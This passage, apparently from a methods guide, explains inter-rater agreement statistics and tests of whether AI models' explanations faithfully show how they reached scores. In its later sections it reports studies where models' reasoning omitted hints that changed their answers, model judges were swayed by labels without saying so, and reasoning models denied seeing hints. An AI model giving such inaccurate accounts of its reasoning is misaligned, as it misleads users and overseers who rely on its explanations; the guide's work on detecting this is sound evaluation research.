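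| AC2 | Ordered categories, numbers | Two or more | Allowed |
| ICC | Numbers | Two or more | Standard versions need complete data |

Vanbelle and colleagues note that agreement among more than two raters can be defined as agreement among all raters, agreement among a majority, or average agreement over all pairs, which is the most common choice. The figures can differ a lot. For example, if three raters answer a yes-or-no question and pairs agree on 90% of items on average, all three agree on 85%.

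AC1 also depends on how many options the form has. If the evaluator in the first example adds a "can't judge" option that nobody uses and counts it as a third category, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.87, while kappa stays at 0.80.

### When nearly every answer is yes

When most explanations are good, raters say yes to most of them. Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations. They both say yes to 88, both say no to 2, and disagree on 10, with each rater saying yes to 5 of those. They agree on 90% of the explanations, and each says yes 93% of the time. Two people who gave that many yes answers at random would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of the explanations. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89.

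The raters still disagree ten times, but kappa has fallen from 0.80 to 0.23 and AC1 has risen from 0.80 to 0.89. This is an example of a ceiling effect, in which ratings cluster at the top of the scale and so vary little.

Supporters of AC1 regard the low kappa as an artefact. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out two of their arguments. First, raters may say yes to most items because they correctly recognise that most items deserve it, and they get no credit for this skill under kappa. Second, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is calculated as if raters guessed on every item, when in practice they do not.

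A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are bad. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of mismatches, wrongly flag 5% of sound explanations, and make their errors independently. If half of the explanations are mismatched, their kappa will be about 0.72. If only 5% are mismatched, it will be about 0.41, although the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

A high AC1 doesn't prove the raters are good, either. The table compares the two examples with two pairs of raters who can't detect mismatches. Agreement on "no" is the chance that, when one rater says no, the other does too.

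| Raters | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 joint yes, 45 joint no, 10 splits | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 88 joint yes, 2 joint no, 10 splits | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Each says no to a random 7% | 87% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| One says no to 7%, the other never does | 93% | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

AC1 mostly reflects agreement about the sound explanations, which are easy to agree on because there are so many. Raters who flag explanations at random get an AC1 of 0.85, almost as high as that of the pair who read them. The pair with the highest AC1 in the table never agree on a mismatch.

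*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 for annotators who checked a model's output. Kappa was exactly 0 in some subsets because one annotator had given the same answer every time. The study attributes this to skewed data and concludes from the other two measures that agreement was strong at every stage. That conclusion is too strong for the subsets where kappa was 0, because the annotators can't have agreed on any of the errors that one of them marked.

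Evaluators should therefore report agreement on the faulty items separately. For two raters, this agreement is twice the number of items both marked "no", divided by the total number of "no" answers from both raters. In the lopsided example it is 2 × 2 / (7 + 7) = 0.29, while agreement on "yes" is 2 × 88 / (93 + 93) = 0.95. Readers can tell from both figures that the raters agree about which items are sound but usually disagree about which are faulty. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports a similar gap, with average agreement of 0.97 on the absence of findings and 0.25 on their presence.

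Agreement on faults also falls when faults are rare, so low agreement doesn't prove that the raters are poor. Deliberately including rationales that don't match their scores tests the raters more directly.

Some researchers leave kappa out when the data are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, relies on percentage agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. For yes-or-no ratings, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of ratings that agree, so it adds no information beyond percentage agreement. It is better to report percentage agreement, kappa or alpha, AC1 if wanted, and the full table of joint answers, so that readers can calculate the other measures themselves.

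Verbal labels make the choice of coefficient matter even more. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of decisions, which gave a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885. The same ratings were therefore "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1.

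### Low agreement in two real studies

In *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), three annotators rated 100 answers from a system that searches the Danish national encyclopedia. Faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved articles supported the answer, averaged 4.78 out of 5, but alpha was only 0.01. The other two qualities each averaged about 4.2, with alphas of 0.50 and 0.60.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the near-zero alpha to ratings crowding at the top rather than to real disagreement. They mistakenly add that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly every item had the same rating. If all three annotators gave a 4 to the same five answers and a 5 to the rest, alpha would be 1. An alpha of 0.01 means that their lower ratings coincided hardly more often than by chance. The answers may well have been good on the whole, as the average suggests,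 but the annotators did not agree on which ones were worse.

The annotators' average faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.59 with a model judge's ratings, which is hard to explain if the annotators' ratings were pure noise. If the annotators were equally reliable and their errors independent, an alpha of 0.01 would limit this correlation to about 0.17. One annotator may have lowered ratings for the same faults as the judge, while the other two gave almost everything a 5. A table of each annotator's ratings would show whether this happened.

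The second case shows why such a breakdown is useful. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) used human raters to check whether a program had correctly marked models' answers to mathematics and logic questions. Raters A and B agreed on 84% of the 100 answers they both checked. Their kappa of 0.38 suggests a serious problem, but their AC1 of 0.82 does not.

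The problem was rater B. Among answers that two marking programs had both judged wrong, B accepted 12 of 27 as correct, while A accepted 1 of 23 and a third rater, C, accepted none of 26. Of the 16 answers on which A and B disagreed, C agreed with A on 14 and with B on one. A and C agreed on 97% of answers, with a kappa of 0.90. In this case kappa was a better warning than percent agreement, but only the breakdown by rater showed that the problem was B.

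Ratings on a scale can have the same problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries from a legal study. On one quality, they gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, but their weighted kappa was -0.11. The paper calls this a textbook case of the kappa paradox and prefers AC2. Still, a negative kappa means the annotators disagreed more than chance would predict, given how often each of them used each rating. Their ratings are useful for showing that both found the summaries mostly good, but they can't be used to identify the weaker ones.

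### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient does not show why raters disagree. They may have been careless, understood the question differently, or held different opinions, and each of these causes leaves different signs.

| What to check | Careless rating | Unclear question | Difference of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious planted mismatches | The rater misses many | Raters usually catch them | Raters catch them |
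| Where disagreements fall | One rater against the others, on all kinds of output | Many raters, on one question or one kind of output | The same people on the same side, mostly on borderline outputs |
| The same outputs a few weeks later | The rater's answers change | Answers may change or stay the same | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Reasons the raters give | Missing, or unrelated to the output | They describe different questions | They describe the same question but weigh the evidence differently |

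No single sign is enough to identify the cause of a disagreement. A rater may misread a question the same way every time, so stable answers don't rule out an unclear question. The raters' reasons are the best way to tell the last two causes apart, and a ten-minute conversation about five disputed outputs is often more useful than calculating another coefficient.

If a rater has been careless, someone else should redo the batch. The evaluator should also set the rule for excluding raters before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to drop whoever disagrees with the expected answer. Ariel and colleagues replaced rater B's ratings with rater C's, but also reported the result with B included. The raters judged 98.1% of the disputed answers correct without B and 95.3% with B, so the replacement made little difference to their conclusion.

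If raters disagree because the question is unclear, adding more raters won't help, because they will also interpret it differently. The evaluator has to reword or split the question and try it on new outputs. A comment box can reveal the cause of the disagreement. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers whether a system's answer was correct. One wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Someone who assumes that an answer is right until shown otherwise would rate the same output differently, and both would be following the instructions. The near-zero agreement on severity in the PTSD study may have had a similar cause.

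Two clinicians may read the example explanation carefully and still disagree about the score. One may think that three bad nights and a tight chest justify a 12, while the other accepts the 9 because the garden brings relief. The evaluator should report the split, such as "six of ten clinicians accepted the score", and check whether it is related to their training or role. Making the clinicians discuss the case until they agree would hide the disagreement from users, who need to know about it.

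Differences in strictness can belong to either of the last two groups. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify the same 20 recordings of babies' heartbeats. One calls 12 abnormal and two others call only 6 abnormal. If the guidelines never defined "abnormal", adding a definition may bring their ratings closer. If they already share a definition, they probably differ on how much risk to accept, and someone has to decide whose standard the evaluation will use.

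### When low agreement is acceptable

Schuff and colleagues argue that low agreement is not always a defect. They had 75 crowdworkers rate answers from 15 question-answering systems, including five artificial ones that mixed correct or random answers with correct or random evidence. Five workers were assigned to each system, and each worker saw 25 of its answers. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.30 for whether the explanation helped the worker decide if the answer was correct, and 0.33 for whether it helped the worker understand how the model reached the answer.

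They accept that such figures would usually indicate poor labels for individual explanations. But they wanted to know how people respond to each system and how those responses relate to automatic scores, rather than to label individual explanations. People's responses really do differ, and removing the differences would have removed part of the subject of the study. They also argue that suitable statistics can deal with noise in individual ratings, so whole systems can still be compared.

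A large difference between average ratings is convincing even if workers don't agree closely. On a seven-point scale of how much an explanation helped workers judge the answer, explanations with the correct evidence averaged 6.2, while those with random evidence for the same correct answers averaged 2.4.

The ratings are less convincing for small differences between systems. Seven of the ten real systems had averages between 6.1 and 6.3. If workers' strictness has a standard deviation of one point, the average of five workers has a standard error of about 0.45, however many answers each worker rates. A system could therefore move several places in the ranking depending on which five workers rated it. Having every worker rate answers from every system would largely remove this problem.

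The argument also doesn't cover questions with a right answer. People can reasonably differ on whether an explanation is helpful, but not on whether the speaker said "worried about money". It doesn't cover disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear wording either. Schuff and colleagues used two attention checks to filter out workers who didn't read the material, but the comment about the "default answer" suggests that the wording caused some of the variation. An evaluator who wants to treat disagreement as opinion should first rule out carelessness and unclear wording.

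In an evaluation of anxiety scores, low agreement would be acceptable for a question such as "Would this explanation help you decide what to ask the patient?" But it would be a serious problem if the evaluator used the ratings to decide which explanations a nurse may see.

### The same rating for different reasons

Raters can also agree on a rating but not on the reasons for it. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts and two language models rated 71 short technical explanations with the same rubric and justified each rating. The experts' justifications varied more in meaning than the models', even when the experts had given the same rating.

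The study is exploratory, and two experts are too few to show how common this is. It used a program to measure how similar the texts were, and the program can't distinguish compatible reasons from conflicting ones. The models' texts may also have been more similar just because the models had similar training, so the similarity is not evidence that their reasons were better.

The finding still matters for keyword support. Two raters may both reject "worried about money", one because the speaker denies the worry and the other because the rater thinks money has nothing to do with anxiety. They agree on the rating, but the second rater has missed the negation and might accept "worried about my health" from someone who said "I'm not worried about my health". The evaluator can catch this by asking raters to pick a reason from a short list whenever they reject a keyword, and measuring agreement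 on those reasons too.

### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 items is an estimate, but Vanbelle and colleagues cite a review of 49 medical studies, few of which reported confidence intervals. In the lopsided example, the usual large-sample formulas give 95% confidence intervals of -0.09 to 0.56 for kappa and 0.81 to 0.96 for AC1. In the balanced example, kappa's interval is narrower, from 0.68 to 0.92.

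Kappa is so uncertain in the lopsided example because it depends heavily on the two joint no answers. If the raters had disagreed on one of those two explanations, kappa would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.23. Agreement on "no" is just as uncertain, with an interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.62. AC1's interval is narrow mostly because of the 88 joint yes answers, so it does not mean that AC1 measures agreement on faults any better.

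To measure agreement on faults, the evaluator needs more faulty outputs and can find them by adding outputs that an earlier check flagged as possible mismatches. Kappa and AC1 both depend on the mix of good and bad outputs, so the evaluator should report how the sample was drawn and avoid comparing coefficients from samples with different mixes.

For alpha, or for several runs of the same account, a bootstrap is usually easier than a formula. It resamples whole accounts, as Narayanan did with articles, and recalculates the coefficient for each of a few thousand samples. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

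The interval around an agreement coefficient doesn't show how much the result would change with a different coefficient. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists rated models' treatment recommendations for 151 patients on a four-point scale. AC2 was 0.704 (interval 0.668 to 0.741) and alpha was 0.633 (interval 0.604 to 0.669). The intervals barely overlap, although both were calculated from the same ratings.

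### What averaging raters gains

If raters' errors are independent, the average of several ratings is more reliable than one. When a single rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the reliability of a single rater is r = 0.40, the reliability of the average rating is 0.67 with three raters, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten, so the first few extra raters help most. The evaluator should state whether a published ICC describes one rater or the average of several.

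*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) reports ICCs for the average of three people's ratings of short stories. These range from 0.28 for how surprising the ending was to 0.56 for complexity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rater would have an ICC of about 0.11 to 0.30. Raising the reliability of the average to 0.80 would take about 10 raters for complexity and 31 for surprise. Improving the question would be cheaper than adding that many raters.

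The intervals are also wide. The ICC for coherence was 0.29, plus or minus 0.28, even though the raters scored more than 1,000 stories. Rating more stories would probably not have narrowed the interval much, because the method treats the three raters as a sample from a larger group, and three is a very small sample.

Chhun and colleagues also had three crowdworkers look for faults in 100 explanations a model had written for its story ratings. They reported unsubstantiated claims in 31% of the explanations, with an AC1 of 0.60 and an interval from 0.47 to 0.74. They reported poor syntax in 2%, with an AC1 of 0.97. If 2% means six of the 300 ratings, AC1 would have been 0.96 even if no two workers had flagged the same explanation. The AC1 for unsubstantiated claims is therefore more informative than the one for syntax.

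With yes-or-no ratings, a majority vote replaces the average, but it can catch only slightly more mismatches than a single rater. Suppose each of three raters independently catches 60% of mismatches and wrongly flags 2% of sound explanations. A majority vote catches 65% of mismatches and wrongly flags about 0.1% of sound explanations. Treating an explanation as suspect when any rater flags it catches 94% of mismatches but wrongly flags about 6% of sound explanations. When mismatches are rare and missing one is serious, the evaluator can send every explanation with at least one flag to a fourth, more experienced person, who makes the final decision.

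## Testing whether the explanation shows how the score was produced

High ratings for match and keyword support don't show how the model produced the score, because raters see only the finished text. To find out what the score depended on, the evaluator has to change something and see whether the score changes.

An explanation can resemble a person's more closely without better showing how the model reached its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify texts and then make a small edit to each text, meant to change the model's own answer. When the models first had to name the reasons for their answers, a larger share of their edits fell on words that people had marked as important, but the edits changed the answers less often. The edits were also smaller, which may explain part of the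 drop. Even so, an evaluator who measured only the overlap with the words people marked would have chosen the less effective method.

### Deleting the cited keywords

If the cited keywords influenced the score, removing them should change it. The test has four steps:

1. Score the original account several times.
2. Remove the cited keywords and score the account again, with the same prompt and settings.
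3. Remove the same number of words at random from the rest of the account, with a new random choice for each run, and score it again.
4. Compare the scores from steps 2 and 3.

Any deletion shortens the account and damages its grammar. The random deletions show how much of the change comes from that damage alone.

In the example record, four of the five keywords suggest more anxiety and "not every night" suggests less. If all five are deleted, the effects could cancel out and leave the score unchanged. It is better to delete the four together (12 words in total), which should lower the score, and to delete "not every night" separately, which should raise it. The table shows invented results for ten runs of each version.

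| Version of the account | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 10, 9, 11, 7, 9, 10, 8, 9 | 9.0 |
| Four cited phrases removed | 6, 5, 7, 6, 4, 8, 6, 5, 7, 6 | 6.0 |
| Twelve other words removed at random | 9, 8, 6, 10, 8, 9, 7, 9, 11, 7 | 8.4 |

Removing the cited phrases lowered the average by 3.0 points and removing random words lowered it by 0.6, a difference of 2.4 points. The standard deviations of the last two rows are 1.15 and 1.51, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.15²/10 + 1.51²/10) = 0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7, so run noise is unlikely to explain the difference. With only one run of each version, the evaluator might have seen an 8 both before and after the deletion, or a fall from 11 to 4.

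Testing one account reveals little about the model in general, so the evaluator should repeat the test on perhaps 50 accounts, calculate the extra effect for each and average the results. Accounts with scores near 0 are a poor choice because their scores have little room to fall.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a deletion test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. For each step in a model's stated reasoning, they blanked out that step in the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The test had no random deletions or unchanged reruns for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of that 10% was noise.

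Accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were deleted, so the deletions harmed more answers than they improved. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite because they compare the rate of improvement among the 8 to 14 questions that each model first got wrong with the rate of harm among the 86 to 92 that it first got right.

### Comparing cited keywords with attribution

Attribution methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate how much each input word influenced the output. Some measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared these methods with asking models for their keywords. They hid the chosen words and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table shows results for three small models, which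 had extra training in deciding how one sentence relates to another.

| Words hidden | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords the model gave when asked | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Words chosen by attribution (Input×Gradient) | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Words chosen by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |

For two of the three models, hiding the model's own keywords changed fewer answers than hiding random words. The keywords were not necessarily worse than random, because the researchers may have hidden fewer words when testing the keywords. The models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text.

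Results also depended on the task. When Llama 3 had to identify medical occupations from biographies without extra training, hiding the keywords it had chosen changed 37% of its answers, compared with 29% for words chosen by attribution and 5% for random words.

Before the extra training, hiding every word in the sentence task changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's answers, because both models heavily favoured one answer whatever the input. Evaluators should therefore also have the model score a blank account. If the blank account gets a 9, a 9 for a real account may depend little on what the speaker said.

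These models are now old, and attribution requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. With an open model, attribution is a useful second check on the keywords, but it can't prove them right or wrong because it is also only an estimate of what influenced the model.

### When deletion misleads

Deleting words can produce text that nobody would say. Removing "slept badly" from the speaker's sentence leaves "Three nights last week I." The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural, and that removing even a comma can change the output. Comparing against random deletions accounts for some of this damage, but random deletions can also create new evidence. For example, removing "not" from "I'm not worried about money" adds a worry to the account. An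 editor can avoid both problems by cutting complete statements and repairing the grammar, for cited and random deletions.

Redundant evidence can hide a real cause. Suppose the speaker had said "I was awake till four" as well as "slept badly", and the model adds three points for any sign of poor sleep. Removing either phrase alone would not change the score, because the other remains, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that sleep did not matter. Removing both would lower the score by three points, so it is better to delete all the evidence of a symptom together. Redundancy may also explain some of the unchanged answers in the medical test by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted one step at a time.

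A model may also answer from what it learned in training and ignore the text. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, avoided this by using only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without a supplied passage. They hid parts of the passage to find the words each model needed, and checked whether the keywords it gave were among them. GPT-4o scored 0.69 out of 1 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.65, but with only 62 questions, this difference is weak evidence that GPT-4o is better at the task.

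Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own outputs. That seems too strong for anxiety scores. A model can't have learned in training how a particular stranger slept last week, and repeated runs and random deletions deal with much of the noise. But a deletion that leaves the score unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because the remaining text may contain the same information.

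### Altering the explanation

The evaluator can edit the explanation and have the model continue from the edited version to a new score, but only if the model writes its explanation before its score. For example, "The trouble does not come every night" could become "The trouble comes every night", while the account stays the same. If the model uses its explanation, the score should rise. The evaluator also needs to generate scores from the original explanation and from a paraphrase, to see how much the score changes when the meaning stays the same.

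In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) built a testbed of this kind for models that mark errors in summaries and stories. The model lists the faulty passages, explains each error, rates its severity from 1 to 5 and then scores the whole text from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list of errors and had the model generate the overall score again. They tested three open models on three datasets, and the table shows the range across the nine combinations.

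| Edit to the list of errors | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Raise every severity rating by two points | 21% to 68% |
| Rewrite the explanations to sound two levels more severe | 8% to 60% |
| Do both | 26% to 79% |
| Add an error that "completely compromises the quality of this text" | 19% to 71% |

Some scores could not fall because they were already at the minimum, but many others stayed the same when they should have fallen, and a few moved the wrong way. In one set of results, reducing every severity rating by one point lowered the overall score for about 10% of the texts that had started with top marks.

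Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to the wording of an explanation than to the severity ratings. Their figures support this when the edits made errors look two levels milder, where wording changed more scores than ratings did in seven of the nine combinations. The reverse was true, also in seven of the nine, when the edits made errors look two levels worse.

The added error is a weaker test than the severity edits because the error is false. The model still has the text as input, and a careful human marker would also disregard a claim that a good summary is worthless. The score may therefore stay the same because the model checked the claim against the text, rather than because its explanations have no effect on its scores.

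Altering the output may also trigger a different process from the one that produced the original score. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the outputs of 12 open reasoning models and classed 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mostly because one part contradicted another without explanation. But its definition also seems to class an output as unfaithful when the model spots the flaw and returns to its original answer, as a careful person would. Han, Lee and Do could not edit the reasoning of closed models, so they tried inserting the flawed reasoning through a conversation. The models often treated it as something the user had written, so they were responding to a user's argument instead of continuing from an explanation they had just generated.

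Another option is to calculate the score from the explanation. Terentowicz and colleagues describe an earlier system, TIGERScore, that adds up the penalties for the errors it lists, so the list determines the score. However, its scores agree less well with human scores. An anxiety model could rate each symptom separately, and a program could add up the ratings. The evaluator would still have to test what caused each rating.

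### Adding an irrelevant cue

Deletion tests only the causes cited in the explanation. To look for others, the evaluator can add a detail that should not matter and see whether the score changes. For example, the evaluator could name the account's file "severe_014" in one version and "file_014" in another, then run each version 20 times. If the average score is 12 with "severe_014" and 9 with "file_014", and no explanation mentions the file name, the explanations have left out a cause.

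The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). It showed that features of the prompt, such as worked examples whose right answer was always "(A)", could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its step-by-step explanation.

Later models also often fail to mention more obvious cues that influence their answers. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to their medical questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude 4.1 Opus chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT-5 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example hardly affected the models. A hint may be relevant, since the user might know the answer, but an explanation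 that omits the hint still misleads the reader.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models as judges of paired summaries. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been much better. The judges saw the pair without labels, with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and then saw the original ones.

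In that last condition, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Some of these changes may have come from being asked twice, because no condition asked the judges to reconsider without new labels. The evidence that labels influenced the first verdict is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured what share of the movement in verdicts was towards the summary that the label favoured. It was 100% for every judge with the original labels and about zero with swapped labels. Judges who preferred a label should have moved towards the other summary when the labels were swapped, so this looks more like a shift towards the same summary whenever labels appear. The measure also doesn't show how many verdicts moved.

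The results for explanations also need caution. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations reportedly changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's formula would give two unrelated texts a score of about 0.5, so these figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

A test of padding is easier to interpret. Adding redundant text to one summary moved 4–11% of verdicts towards it. Asking the judges to consider set criteria first raised this to 9–14%. In a method called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes with quotations and then scores the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to change them. This reduced the shift to 0–2%, but it also produced many more ties than an ordinary prompt, which may account for part of the method's stability. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

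*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compares influence and disclosure more clearly. Six older judges each compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers attached invented labels, such as a date or the author's gender, and then swapped them between the two texts. The shift in the table is the change in how often the judge chose the first text.

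| Judge and label | Shift, in percentage points | Explanations that mention the label | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, date of a story | 71 | 0% | A hidden cause |
| Qwen3-235B, date of a factual answer | 32 | 57% | A cause that the explanations often disclose |
| Qwen3-235B, author's ethnicity on a factual answer | 3 | 46% | A stated reason with little or no effect |
| GPT-4o, author's gender on a factual answer | 2 | 0% | No clear effect |

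Evaluators need to measure both the shift and the mentions because, as the third row shows, an explanation that cites a cue is not necessarily more accurate about what influenced the verdict.

A short explanation has to leave things out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The evaluator can follow up by asking whether anything besides the speaker's words affected the score. Falsely denying such an influence is a more serious fault than omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that had changed their answers.

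### Human graders and their evidence

People can also come up with their explanations after making a decision. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, audited 400 records in which ten expert tutors graded school essays. Each record contained marks on ten criteria and the passages that the tutor cited as evidence. The researchers rebuilt an overall score from the marks and passages, then removed some of them to see how much the score changed. Removing a central criterion lowered the score by an average of 34% for description and 23% for depth of theme. Removing cited passages had little effect, and the researchers suggest that tutors may have chosen the passages to justify marks they had already decided.

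That may be true, but the formula almost guarantees the result. Each cited passage contributes the mark for its criterion, and the formula averages these marks. Three passages for a criterion with a mark of 3 out of 4 give an average of 0.75, and so does one. Removing passages therefore changes nothing until the last one for that criterion is gone. Talsania and colleagues also kept the tutors' real marks fixed, and they caution that the audit does not show what caused those marks. The older psychological research they cite, in which people often could not accurately report what had influenced their judgements, supports the idea better.

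A direct test would have one group of tutors grade the essay as written and another grade it without the cited passages. Until someone does this, evaluators should not treat the evidence people cite as a record of how they reached their scores, or assume that a model citing similar evidence used the same process.

### Predicting the model's other scores

The tests so far mostly look for failures. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Other models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. If a₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it, then

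gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would be a gain of 0.30, because the explanation would have removed 30% of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

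An explanation can also help predict scores without naming their real cause. If worry and poor sleep nearly always occur together, an explanation that cites worry will predict the scores well even if the model responds only to poor sleep. Testing the model on cases where only one is present can show which one affects the score.

### Combining the tests with human ratings

The tests and the ratings should cover the same outputs. Afolabi and colleagues had physicians and laypeople rate answers to questions from a medical forum but ran their deletion and hint tests on exam questions, so their design can't show whether the explanations people trusted were the ones that failed the tests.

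In a deletion test, raters can first mark whether each keyword should raise or lower the score and which passages repeat the same evidence. The evaluator then compares the raters' judgement of whether the keywords support the score with the effect of removing them. The table gives invented results for 60 explanations.

| Raters' judgement of the keywords | Removal has a clear extra effect | No clear extra effect |
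|---|---|---|
| They support the explanation | 24 | 21 |
| They do not support it | 9 | 6 |

Raters accepted the keywords in 45 explanations, but in 21 of these the test found no sign that the keywords mattered more than random words. Those 21 need a second test that also removes redundant evidence. In the nine explanations in the lower row, the model relied on the words it cited, but they were poor evidence, as a hesitation like "erm" would be. These explanations may accurately show how the model produced a bad score, and the fix is to change how the model scores.

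When an evaluator edits the explanation, raters who haven't seen the model's scores can estimate how much the score should change. Suppose they estimate 9 from the original explanation and 14 from the edited one, while the model's average score rises only from 9 to 10. The edit then had a fifth of the effect that the raters' estimates would justify. Without those estimates, the evaluator would know only that the score had risen slightly.

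For cue tests, people should decide whether an explanation mentions the cue, because a text search can miss indirect references. They should first rate the match and the keywords on a copy without the cue, since seeing it may influence those ratings. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that people, like model judges, trusted the same information more when its label named a human author.
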